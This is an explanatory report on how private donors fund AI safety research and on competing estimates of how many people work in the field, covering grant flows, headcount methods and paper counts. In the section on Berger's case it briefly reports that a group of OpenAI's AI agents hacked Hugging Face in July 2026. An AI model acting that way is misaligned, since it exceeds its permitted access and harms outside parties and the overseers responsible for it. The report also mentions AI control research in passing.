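# Private funding of AI safety research and the number of people who do it

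## What AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes experiments on AI systems and work on the laws and institutions around them, and some of the budget goes to training newcomers. The field is small, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that counts two people working half time as one. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to the field within the year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

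### The parts of the field

Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn up by an international group of more than 100 contributors, divides the work into four areas. Risk assessment measures how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Development covers methods for specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and checking the result. Control means monitoring a running system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience, which the group made a separate area only in 2026, prepares institutions for the failures and misuse that get past the other defences. Such research produced Cybench, a standard test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. According to *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025),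 Percy Liang at Stanford University created Cybench with money from Coefficient Giving, and evaluators now use it to examine models before release.

Bengio and colleagues leave policy research out of their agenda, but funders and headcounts usually include it as AI governance, meaning research and policy work on the rules, institutions and agreements that apply to AI. For example, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compile data on AI investment, semiconductors and regulation, which officials can use to see where the supply chains run and which countries and companies control them.

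Fieldbuilding is spending meant to bring more people into the field, through training, fellowships, events and offices. The best-known programme is probably MATS, a research fellowship. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks of work with mentors from companies and nonprofits, a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Ryan Kidd, answering on the programme's behalf, describes it as well funded by Coefficient Giving.

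There is less agreement on how serious a harm must be to count. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Coefficient Giving concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse or humanity's loss of control over AI systems. Bengio and colleagues also include sexual deepfakes and chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs. Researchers who work on sexual deepfakes are therefore part of the field under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but may not be under Coefficient Giving's.

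### Employers and their sources of money

AI safety researchers work at frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Private donors, companies and governments fund their work.

AI companies pay for their own safety teams, which are influential. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared the output of five AI companies with that of six leading American universities from 2020 to March 2025. Other researchers cited safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those from the universities. But citations measure attention, and a much-cited paper on making chatbots reliable may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

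University researchers get money from philanthropists, governments and companies. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and mainly funds academics. The same bulletin lists AI Forge, an American government programme that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work, and a $5 million fund from the training-data company Mercor, which pays a researcher's institution.

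Nonprofits depend most heavily on donors. Redwood Research, which develops ways to control an AI system even if the system tries to subvert them, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some nonprofits have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (a vehicle for the donations of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype), CSET and a fund with backing from the AI industry. CSET itself receives grants from Coefficient Giving, so these funders are not all independent of one another.

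Taxpayers fund government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. It also gives grants through its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had over £27 million available in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller donors also support the project. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. A university scientist on one of these grants is funded by a government body and, indirectly, by an AI company.

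### From a donor to a salary

Wealthy donors can rarely judge AI safety proposals alone. In remarks published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna recalls that she and Moskovitz chose not to hire staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. Instead, they partnered with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a research team that other donors could also use, and that team became Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, who decide which projects should receive a donor's money, investigate a proposal and give it conditional approval, but they do not usually send the money. Coefficient Giving says it submits a formal recommendation to a separate legal entity, which may be its own grantmaking charity, the Good Ventures Foundation, or an outside body such as the National Philanthropic Trust. The outside bodies hold donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor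 recommends gifts. The entity carries out legal checks and then pays. This last step is close to a formality, since over 99 percent of recommended grants pass, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An older guide from Open Philanthropy gives about a month as the typical time for this step, and three to six months or more for complicated cases. The institute can then spend the money on salaries, computing and rent.

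The delay is one reason to separate commitments (money promised) from disbursements (money paid out). A bigger reason is that grants can cover several years. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress. A total of commitments would count all $68 million in a single year, but if the payments are equal, Epoch AI receives less than $23 million a year. The gap can also be wide across a whole foundation. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements for all its causes and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund takes from the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy*.

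Some funders give money to a fund or person who then passes it on, which is called regranting. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 as general support for three years, and has since become a funder itself. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Many went to individuals, and the final recipient may be someone living on the grant while moving into the field. Adding BlueDot's grants to Coefficient Giving's risks counting some of the same dollars twice.

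Donors also differ in how much of the decision they leave to others. Those who use an adviser keep the final say. For example, one private donor reviews AI safety proposals with Coefficient Giving and decides on each one, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser, moves most of its clients' money through similar recommendations. In a pooled fund, donors contribute money and the managers choose the grants. Astralis, a British foundation, runs one with more than a dozen donors and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

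### Why private donors paid first

Open Philanthropy began funding this work in 2015, two years before researchers introduced the design behind modern language models. In 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI would bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution by 2036. A government would have struggled to defend a budget on those odds, but a foundation only had to persuade its donors that a small chance of an enormous outcome was worth some money.

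*Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, gives an economic explanation of why others held back from funding safety research. Berger is the chief executive of Coefficient Giving and Oehlsen also works there, so they are explaining their own employer's role, but the reasoning is standard. Lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good because everybody benefits, including those who paid nothing. A company that bears the whole cost of a safety advance gets only a small part of the benefit, so it spends less than society would want. Competition adds to the problem, because time and staff devoted to safety can't be used to improve products. Governments could correct this, but they have moved more slowly than the technology, and no group of voters naturally pushes for action on a risk that is global and without precedent.

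The argument is weaker for safety work that customers will pay for. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop an AI agent from deleting a client's files, and Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to selling agents. Berger and Oehlsen themselves say that safety often makes a technology more useful. The market leaves out work such as independent testing of a company's models, or research on dangers that have not yet cost anybody money, and donors have funded roughly this kind of work.

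*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, records almost no funding before 2014, then grants mostly from philanthropists, and a wave of national institutes from 2023. Its claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because its itemised grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025.

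### Berger's case and the question of who chooses

Berger thinks philanthropy still has this role even though governments are now involved. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he argued that donors can pay for public goods before the state is ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire experts donors have trained. He added that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

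Berger's best evidence is Redwood Research, which he says would not exist without philanthropy. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. The case shows that donors had built something useful before most people saw a need for it. The arrangement is also awkward because, as The Next Web observed, one foundation's grantee did part of the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading company's worst incident. Experts can also move in the opposite direction from the one Berger predicts. Geoffrey Irving, who has served as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, now leads Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

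One worry is that a few rich people then choose the priorities. Manifund's estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion across thirteen funders, with some overlap, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, close to Tallinn's $34 million. Few people advise the donors, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that new hires would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. Many of the early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good.

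Berger answers that philanthropy should be "non-majoritarian", backing causes that have a strong ethical argument but that neither voters nor markets would support. This is a fair defence of funding AI safety when hardly anybody cared about it. It is a weaker defence of choices within the field, because there is no majority view to go against on whether the next $10 million should go to control research or to policy. A foundation that made the wrong choice would also not lose votes or customers for it.

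Coefficient Giving conceded much of this in its 2025 appeal for more funders, acknowledging that it holds a concentrated share of the money and has blind spots. Good Ventures declines some proposals that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and the appeal cites conservative policy groups as an example. Policy organisations especially need several backers, because politicians look at who funds them. The staff do fund people who disagree with one another, including the teams behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons, but that diversity depends on one funder's willingness to pay for it. Other donors offer a firmer check. For example, Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund,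 which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023 with money from several donors, was already paying for such work.

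## Counting researchers one organisation at a time

There is no register of AI safety researchers, so the usual way to count them is to list the organisations that do the work, estimate how many people each one employs for it, and add up the estimates. The total of about 1,100 FTEs comes from a list of this kind, which Stephen McAleese compiled for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* in September 2025. It is hard to decide who belongs on the list, and harder still to work out from a list made in one year how fast the field has been growing.

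### From a list to a total

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. He made one list for technical AI safety and another for what he calls non-technical work, which covers governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy. He recorded each organisation's founding year and kind of work, and estimated its FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced. He describes the final number as "an intuitive guess".

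Some employers appear on both lists. OpenAI has 15 FTEs on the technical list and 10 on the non-technical list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, is on the technical list with ten people and a closing date of 2024, and on the non-technical list as an advocacy group of five founded that year. The institute stayed open, and McAleese used these dates to record a change in what it did.

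The technical organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs. The six largest entries are Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the model-testing group METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the start-up Goodfire. Together they have 210 people, more than a third of the total. The 38 organisations with five people or fewer have only 128 between them. Missing a dozen tiny groups would therefore distort the count less than badly misjudging the size of two or three large employers.

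### Hilton's estimate of 400

Benjamin Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, tried to estimate both the number of people in the field and how uncertain that number was. He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The organisation wanted to know how neglected the problem was, because one more person usually makes a bigger difference where few people already work on a problem.

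Hilton defined the field narrowly, counting only time spent on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He left out work on other harms from AI, even where it might help indirectly. He also excluded people still training for the field, and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use, unless they designed the systems mainly for that purpose. People working on neighbouring problems, such as preventing wars between great powers, did not count either, although such a war could affect how AI develops.

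He made three estimates with these rules. For one, he used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, to look at how many staff and researchers each organisation had. For another, he adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that also allowed for some academic work outside the dedicated organisations. For the third, he reused McAleese's 2022 list with small changes to the categories.

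| Starting point | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined the means by taking their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

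- Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312
- Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which Hilton published as around 400. About three quarters of these people do technical work. A geometric mean suits figures that could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, because one very high estimate raises it less than it raises an ordinary average. An ordinary average would have been about 458, mostly because of Leech's estimate of 580.

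Hilton assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and arrived at a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. As a rough check, taking geometric means of the ends of the intervals in the table and then adding the results for technical and governance work gives about 150 to 1,080. The published range is a little narrower, which is reasonable because both parts of the field are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

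AI Watch and McAleese's list give almost the same total, 347 and 348. But Hilton's count from AI Watch has nearly twice as many governance people as McAleese's list and far fewer technical ones. These differences happened to cancel, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. AI Watch also had gaps. One critic at about that time could not find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI in it, and those four have 84 FTEs between them in McAleese's 2025 tables. Hilton acknowledged that missing organisations could make the AI Watch figures too low, and that people who had left or were listed more than once could make them too high.

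McAleese had also arrived at about 400 people in 2022, with 300 in technical work and 100 in other work. The two results do not independently confirm each other, because McAleese's list is one of Hilton's three inputs. Hilton hoped the errors would roughly cancel out. Misjudgements about individual employers may well do so, but overlooking an organisation can only lower the total.

Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, or support staff, from the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations where AI Watch had enough data. The mean was 770, which he published as about 800, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 2,357. The interval is so wide that the estimate is useful mainly as a warning that counting employees may give a very different total from counting researchers.

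Until December 2022, the 80,000 Hours page gave 300 people instead of 400. Hilton says the change came from a better estimate and had little to do with growth. He had spent three or four hours on the old figure and about two days on the new one. He stopped there because the field looked highly neglected at either number, so a more exact count would not change anybody's decision. That is sensible for career advice, but it doesn't help someone who wants a growth rate, because a correction of 100 people in a field of 400 looks just like a year of rapid growth.

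A reader asked McAleese how many people the field needed, since the page didn't make clear whether 80,000 Hours wanted 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like a minimum, judging by similar problems in the past. The comparisons under his post include the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, though that figure came from ChatGPT with a web search. A few thousand would be well above the 1,100 he had counted.

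### McAleese's counts and growth curves

McAleese estimated that by September 2025 there were about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 three years earlier. He then estimated the size of the field in every year from 2010 and fitted a curve to the results. For technical work he found exponential growth of 21 percent a year in FTEs and 24 percent in organisations. At that rate, the number of technical FTEs doubles in a little over three and a half years.

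McAleese found that a straight line fitted the points for non-technical work well, but he reports growth of about 30 percent a year for both people and organisations. A straight line adds the same number each year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger. The 30 percent is probably an average over the whole period. In his table the only non-technical organisation in 2010 is DeepMind, with ten people. Growth from 10 people to 500 in fifteen years averages 30 percent a year, as does growth from one organisation to 49.

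The 30 percent annual growth rate shouldn't be used for forecasts because it depends on a single doubtful entry. McAleese estimated that DeepMind had ten governance staff in 2025, and his method assumes that it also had ten in 2010, the year it was founded. If it had started with one, the same calculation would give 51 percent a year.

For technical work, McAleese had fitted a curve to his earlier list, which gave a forecast of 484 FTEs in 2025. He counted 604, so the forecast was about 20 percent too low. This was mainly because the curve was already too low in 2022, at a little over 200 when he had counted 300 people. Growth from 300 to 604 was 26 percent a year, slightly slower than the 28 percent his model assumed. Three years of growth at 28 percent from 300 would have given about 630.

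### Projecting today's staff into the past

No one compiled detailed lists in most of the earlier years, so McAleese had to reconstruct them. In 2025 he did this by giving each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety staff in his table, so he counts 30 there in 2010 as well. His estimates therefore show growth only when somebody founds an organisation, because staff hired later are also counted in all the earlier years.

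A reader who had been around the field in 2015 objected that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, compared with the 50 or so on McAleese's graph. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and blamed the rule. He suggested that starting each organisation at one person and letting it grow steadily, as he had done in 2022, might be more realistic, though this would be wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off.

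The 2025 table has the founding years and headcounts needed to try both rules. In the calculation below, organisations that have closed grow until their closing date.

| Year | Technical FTEs if each organisation always had its present size | Technical FTEs if each grew steadily from one person | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, from a reader's memory |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | Under 50, in McAleese's 2022 series |
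| 2022 | 386 | 158 | About 300, in McAleese's 2022 count |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

Assuming steady growth works better for 2015, where it gives 25 people and the reader remembered no more than 30. For 2022 it gives barely half the number that McAleese counted at the time. Many of the larger organisations date from 2021 or 2022, and some must have hired quickly at the start. The constant-size rule gives numbers that are too high in both years.

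The choice greatly affects the estimate of recent growth. From 2022 to 2025, the number of technical staff rises by 16 percent a year if organisations were always their present size, and by 56 percent if they grew steadily from one person. One commenter compared the fitted 21 percent with growth of perhaps 30 to 40 percent a year among researchers who make AI more capable, and inferred that safety was falling behind. McAleese's table isn't enough to tell whether it is, because 30 to 40 percent lies well inside the range that the two rules produce.

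Another commenter took the same history as a sign that the current count is also too low. McAleese's new series has more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, whereas his 2022 series had fewer than 50 for that year, and he has consistently revised past years upward. The commenter suggested that each time McAleese updates the list, he notices people who have been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the current list is missing people he will find only later. The commenter estimated that the true number is 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's count, which for technical work would mean about 900 to 1,200 FTEs instead of 604.

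McAleese called it a good observation and said he had revised the figures because he had included more organisations and changed the rule for projecting them back. Only the added organisations support the commenter's argument, and the change of rule is enough to explain the whole revision for 2016. The old rule gives 34 people for that year when applied to the new, longer list, which is still below 50. The evidence for the estimate of 50 to 100 percent is therefore weak.

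The constant-size rule will also keep raising past totals even if McAleese never finds another overlooked organisation. If Anthropic's safety staff doubled from 40 to 80, the next edition of the table would show 80 people at Anthropic in 2021, its founding year, and the total for every year from 2021 on would rise by 40.

### Errors in individual headcounts

The entries for particular employers are better evidence of an undercount, most clearly those for companies. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone was above 40, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low.

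McAleese answered that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He accepted that his count could be too low, because the companies had been growing rapidly. He added that a company may have many employees who work on safety some of the time, and their hours could add up to many FTEs. Staff pages would not show those hours.

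Other technical entries look low too. The table lists 50 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, which now has more than 100 technical staff, though some of that gap may be recent hiring. It lists ten at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there told McAleese that the right number was about 18. The same researcher complained that Chinese groups were missing, and argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another label. McAleese agreed about the labels. Estimates that try to include such academics are much higher.

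One error, by contrast, inflated the total. Apart Research, which organises research hackathons, was on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader asked whether the larger entry included hackathon volunteers. McAleese said it was simply a mistake, and the corrected table has a single entry of 30. The active total fell by less than 3 percent, from 620 to 604, but the individual guesses varied far more, with the same organisation listed at 10, 40 and then 30 people within one project.

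The known problems with the non-technical list are mostly overcounts. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies many ethical and social questions about AI. A member of the centre told him that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks from very advanced systems. In 2022, after a similar complaint, McAleese had cut his estimate for the centre to about four people. The rise from 4 to 25 therefore largely reflects a change in whom he counted.

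He also listed ten people at the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing Chinese institutions that has no staff of its own. The largest non-technical entry, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI law. A tenth of the non-technical total therefore depends on how much of that office's work counts as safety.

These overcounts matter for the growth figures as well as the total, because McAleese's non-technical count rose from 100 to 500 in three years. Organisations founded since 2022 account for about half of the increase. The rest comes from older organisations that either hired many people or were missing or undercounted in the earlier list. As separate evidence of growth, McAleese cites Google Scholar, where 45 researchers used the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. But researchers choose their own labels,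 so some of the newcomers may have been doing the same research for years and changed only their profiles.

Together, the corrections suggest that 600 is too low for technical work and that 500 may be too high for non-technical work, at least on a definition as strict as Hilton's. The total of 1,100 is probably more reliable than either part, but the range around it should still be wide. Hilton's range ran from half his central figure to two and a half times it, and McAleese used much the same method but gave no range.

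### Estimates since September 2025

McAleese's count remains the most recent detailed one. In the spring of 2026, MATS paid for a new map of the field, with the headcount and spending of every organisation, and planned to publish it later in the year. The contractor who compiled it had the usual difficulties. One man held senior positions at four organisations because he had helped to fund them, and the contractor could easily have counted him four times. The map also included a programme for young researchers that devotes an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as climate and global health.

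In March, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, of how many people at AI companies work on safety. According to Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, her estimate was about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 105 at the same companies, including governance staff but nobody at xAI. Replacing his number with hers would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,370. However, Mentat points out that the column does not define safety work, and it may use a much looser definition than McAleese, who counts full-time teams.

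Nobody has counted the field as of December 2026, so any figure for that date is an extrapolation. Fifteen more months of growth at 21 percent a year would take technical work from 604 to about 770 FTEs. If non-technical work kept adding about 33 people a year, its average since 2010, it would reach 540, for a total of roughly 1,300. If it instead grew at the doubtful rate of 30 percent a year, the total would be about 1,450. The technical estimate alone would range from 730 to 1,060 if annual growth since 2022 was really between 16 and 56 percent. All of these figures assume that growth in 2026 followed the earlier trend, even though the field's largest funder sharply increased its spending that year.

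## Why broader definitions give larger counts

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours once used Hilton's estimate of 400 people, but now says in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that a few thousand work on the most serious risks from AI. That is probably at least twice the 1,100 FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Growth since September 2025 would account for only a few hundred of the extra people. Most of the difference comes from the estimates' different definitions of the field. Counts based on published research use even broader definitions and include tens of thousands of papers.

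### The estimate of a few thousand

80,000 Hours cites the count of 1,100 when arguing that the risks from AI are neglected. It suggests that this count may be too low, because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that the true number is a few thousand, but gives no calculation. For comparison, it notes that the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and that the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

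The explanation about branding is only partly right. McAleese's list includes the European AI Office and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and neither presents itself mainly as an AI safety organisation. He said in a comment on his count that he had included the organisations he could find that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. He was replying to a reader who thought the list was still missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

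80,000 Hours also counts a slightly different group, people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI able to compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Those risks include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, war between great powers, and harm to the welfare of AI systems. Hilton had excluded work on great-power war from his 400. A biologist who studies how to stop AI-designed pathogens could be among the few thousand without appearing in either of the older counts, so the change from 400 to a few thousand is a poor measure of growth.

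The new figure therefore adds informed judgement but no new data, though attendance at a recent workshop makes it plausible. Gleave (2025) reports in *AI in 2025* that more than 300 people attended an alignment workshop in San Diego that December, equal to half of McAleese's worldwide total for technical work. Some were new to the subject and others may work on it only part-time, but they would count under a loose enough definition.

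### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much universities contribute. He started with academic computer scientists who work on AI, of whom he estimated there were 84,000 to 103,000. Most have never worked on the risks from very advanced AI, but some of their research may help anyway. For example, a system that breaks when its input is noisy causes commercial problems as well as safety problems.

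Leech estimated the relevant share of their work with four quantities:

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims to make present systems safe.
- CS is the share of capability research that also helps to make present systems safe.
- SL is the share of research on present safety that also helps with the control of very advanced AI.

The relevant share is (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). Multiplying it by the number of academics gives the amount of relevant work, measured in full-time researchers. Leech then assumed that this work was 80 percent less effective than research aimed directly at the problem.

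The shares below are illustrative and are not Leech's own. They show what happens to 90,000 academics under three sets of assumptions.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| S | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| CS | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| SL | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Relevant share of work | 0.35% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Full-time researchers | 315 | 1,260 | 5,040 |
| After the 80% discount | 63 | 252 | 1,008 |

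The generous result in the table is sixteen times the cautious one, though none of the assumptions is absurd. Uncertainty about the number of academics matters far less, since 103,000 is only 23 percent more than 84,000. SL matters most because it multiplies everything else. If research on today's systems is useless for controlling much more advanced ones, the academic contribution is zero regardless of the number of academics.

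The discount also makes the 252 in the middle column a measure of useful work rather than a count of identifiable people. It treats the work of 1,260 researchers as equal in value to that of 252 specialists. Several readers thought Leech had been too generous to academia. One believed that dedicated safety groups did about 70 percent of the work when weighted by its value, which would require a much larger discount. Another was unsure whether working on a relevant topic without the risks in mind made research 10 percent or 98 percent less useful. Those discounts would change the 252 to 1,134 or 25.

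Leech checked his model by looking for examples, and listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. But he thought two recent pieces of work from dedicated groups were more significant than these. When a reader pointed out that this fitted badly with his claim about academia's productivity, Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across. He later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems fair. Universities do some useful work that a list of safety organisations leaves out, but his method can't show whether that work amounts to dozens of full-time researchers or thousands. This is why Hilton's adaptation of the estimate had such a wide interval.

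Leech's argument is weaker support for the claim that the problem is well staffed, because other causes also benefit from research in neighbouring fields. One commenter noted that nobody would call animal welfare crowded just because many academics study animals.

### Tens of thousands of papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, counts papers instead of people. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 papers related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research.

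The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 papers with at least one American author and says they are 21 percent of all AI safety papers, which implies a total of about 56,000. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of AI research. That implies about two million AI papers, of which a little under 3 percent are about safety.

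The rise from 2 percent to nearly 3 percent may not be real, because ETO also changed its underlying data. In the 2025 edition, American authors had contributed to 30 percent of 45,000 papers, or about 13,500. The newer edition has fewer American papers for a later period of the same length, even though it shows American output growing by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the revision must have removed or reclassified some papers. ETO says it now has more accurate records of where authors work.

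These totals are large partly because ETO defines safety as making sure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. This definition covers research on biased credit-scoring systems and on methods for explaining a model's decisions. But it is less likely than McAleese's to cover research on public policy, and it excludes studies of how AI might eventually destabilise governments. ETO therefore finds far more technical researchers than McAleese does, but may miss some of the people on his governance list.

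ETO finds papers with a trained classifier rather than a simple keyword search. CSET staff labelled a sample of papers by hand, and ETO built rules, many of them based on keywords, to predict those labels. It kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time when they marked a paper as relevant or irrelevant, used them to label many more papers, and trained the classifier on the results. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes includes papers that don't belong.

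### The narrower count at conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a stricter definition and counted 585 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, about one for every 96 in ETO's total for the same years. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 from its title and abstract. It kept "AI safety" for work on advanced models and misalignment, and put work on bias, factual accuracy and the reliability of ordinary systems into separate categories. Much of the difference between the two counts exists because ETO covers research from far more places than three conferences, but the definition must account for some of it.

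By this measure, the number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting the last of that year's three conferences. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar trend at ten conferences, from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, which is close to the first count's 6.1 percent for 2025. Because the two counts used similar categories, their agreement shows that the definition can be applied consistently but is little evidence that it is the right one.

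Silva thinks the usual boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is the wrong one. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in the study mention race, because researchers usually treat discrimination as a matter of AI ethics. Silva argues that this boundary determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. It also affects the field's measured size, since ETO would count a paper on racial bias in a lending system as safety research, while Silva would count it as ethics research.

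The conference papers are good evidence that lists of organisations now miss many researchers. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744, while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers with available text had one. The search for these links misses perhaps a tenth of them, far too few to change this conclusion. Open Philanthropy, the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers from the whole period, about 5 percent.

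More papers usually mean more people. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers came from growth in the number of active authors rather than from more papers per author. But some of the new safety authors may only have changed the systems they study. Under Silva's categories, research on the robustness of an ordinary image classifier counts as reliability, while similar research on securing a highly capable model can count as safety. A scientist who moved from one to the other after 2022 would look like a new safety researcher.

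The conference counts can also miss safety researchers, who often publish in workshops, reports and blog posts instead. The three conferences accepted only 9 papers on AI control, the research for which Redwood is best known, and 26 on policy and governance. The counts may therefore omit a researcher at a dedicated nonprofit, even though they include a student who wrote one paper on making chatbots refuse harmful requests.

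### Why authors outnumber full-time researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted authors as well as papers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and searched them for 114 terms used in safety research and 102 used in ethics. A language model then judged whether each paper with at least one of these terms belonged to either field.

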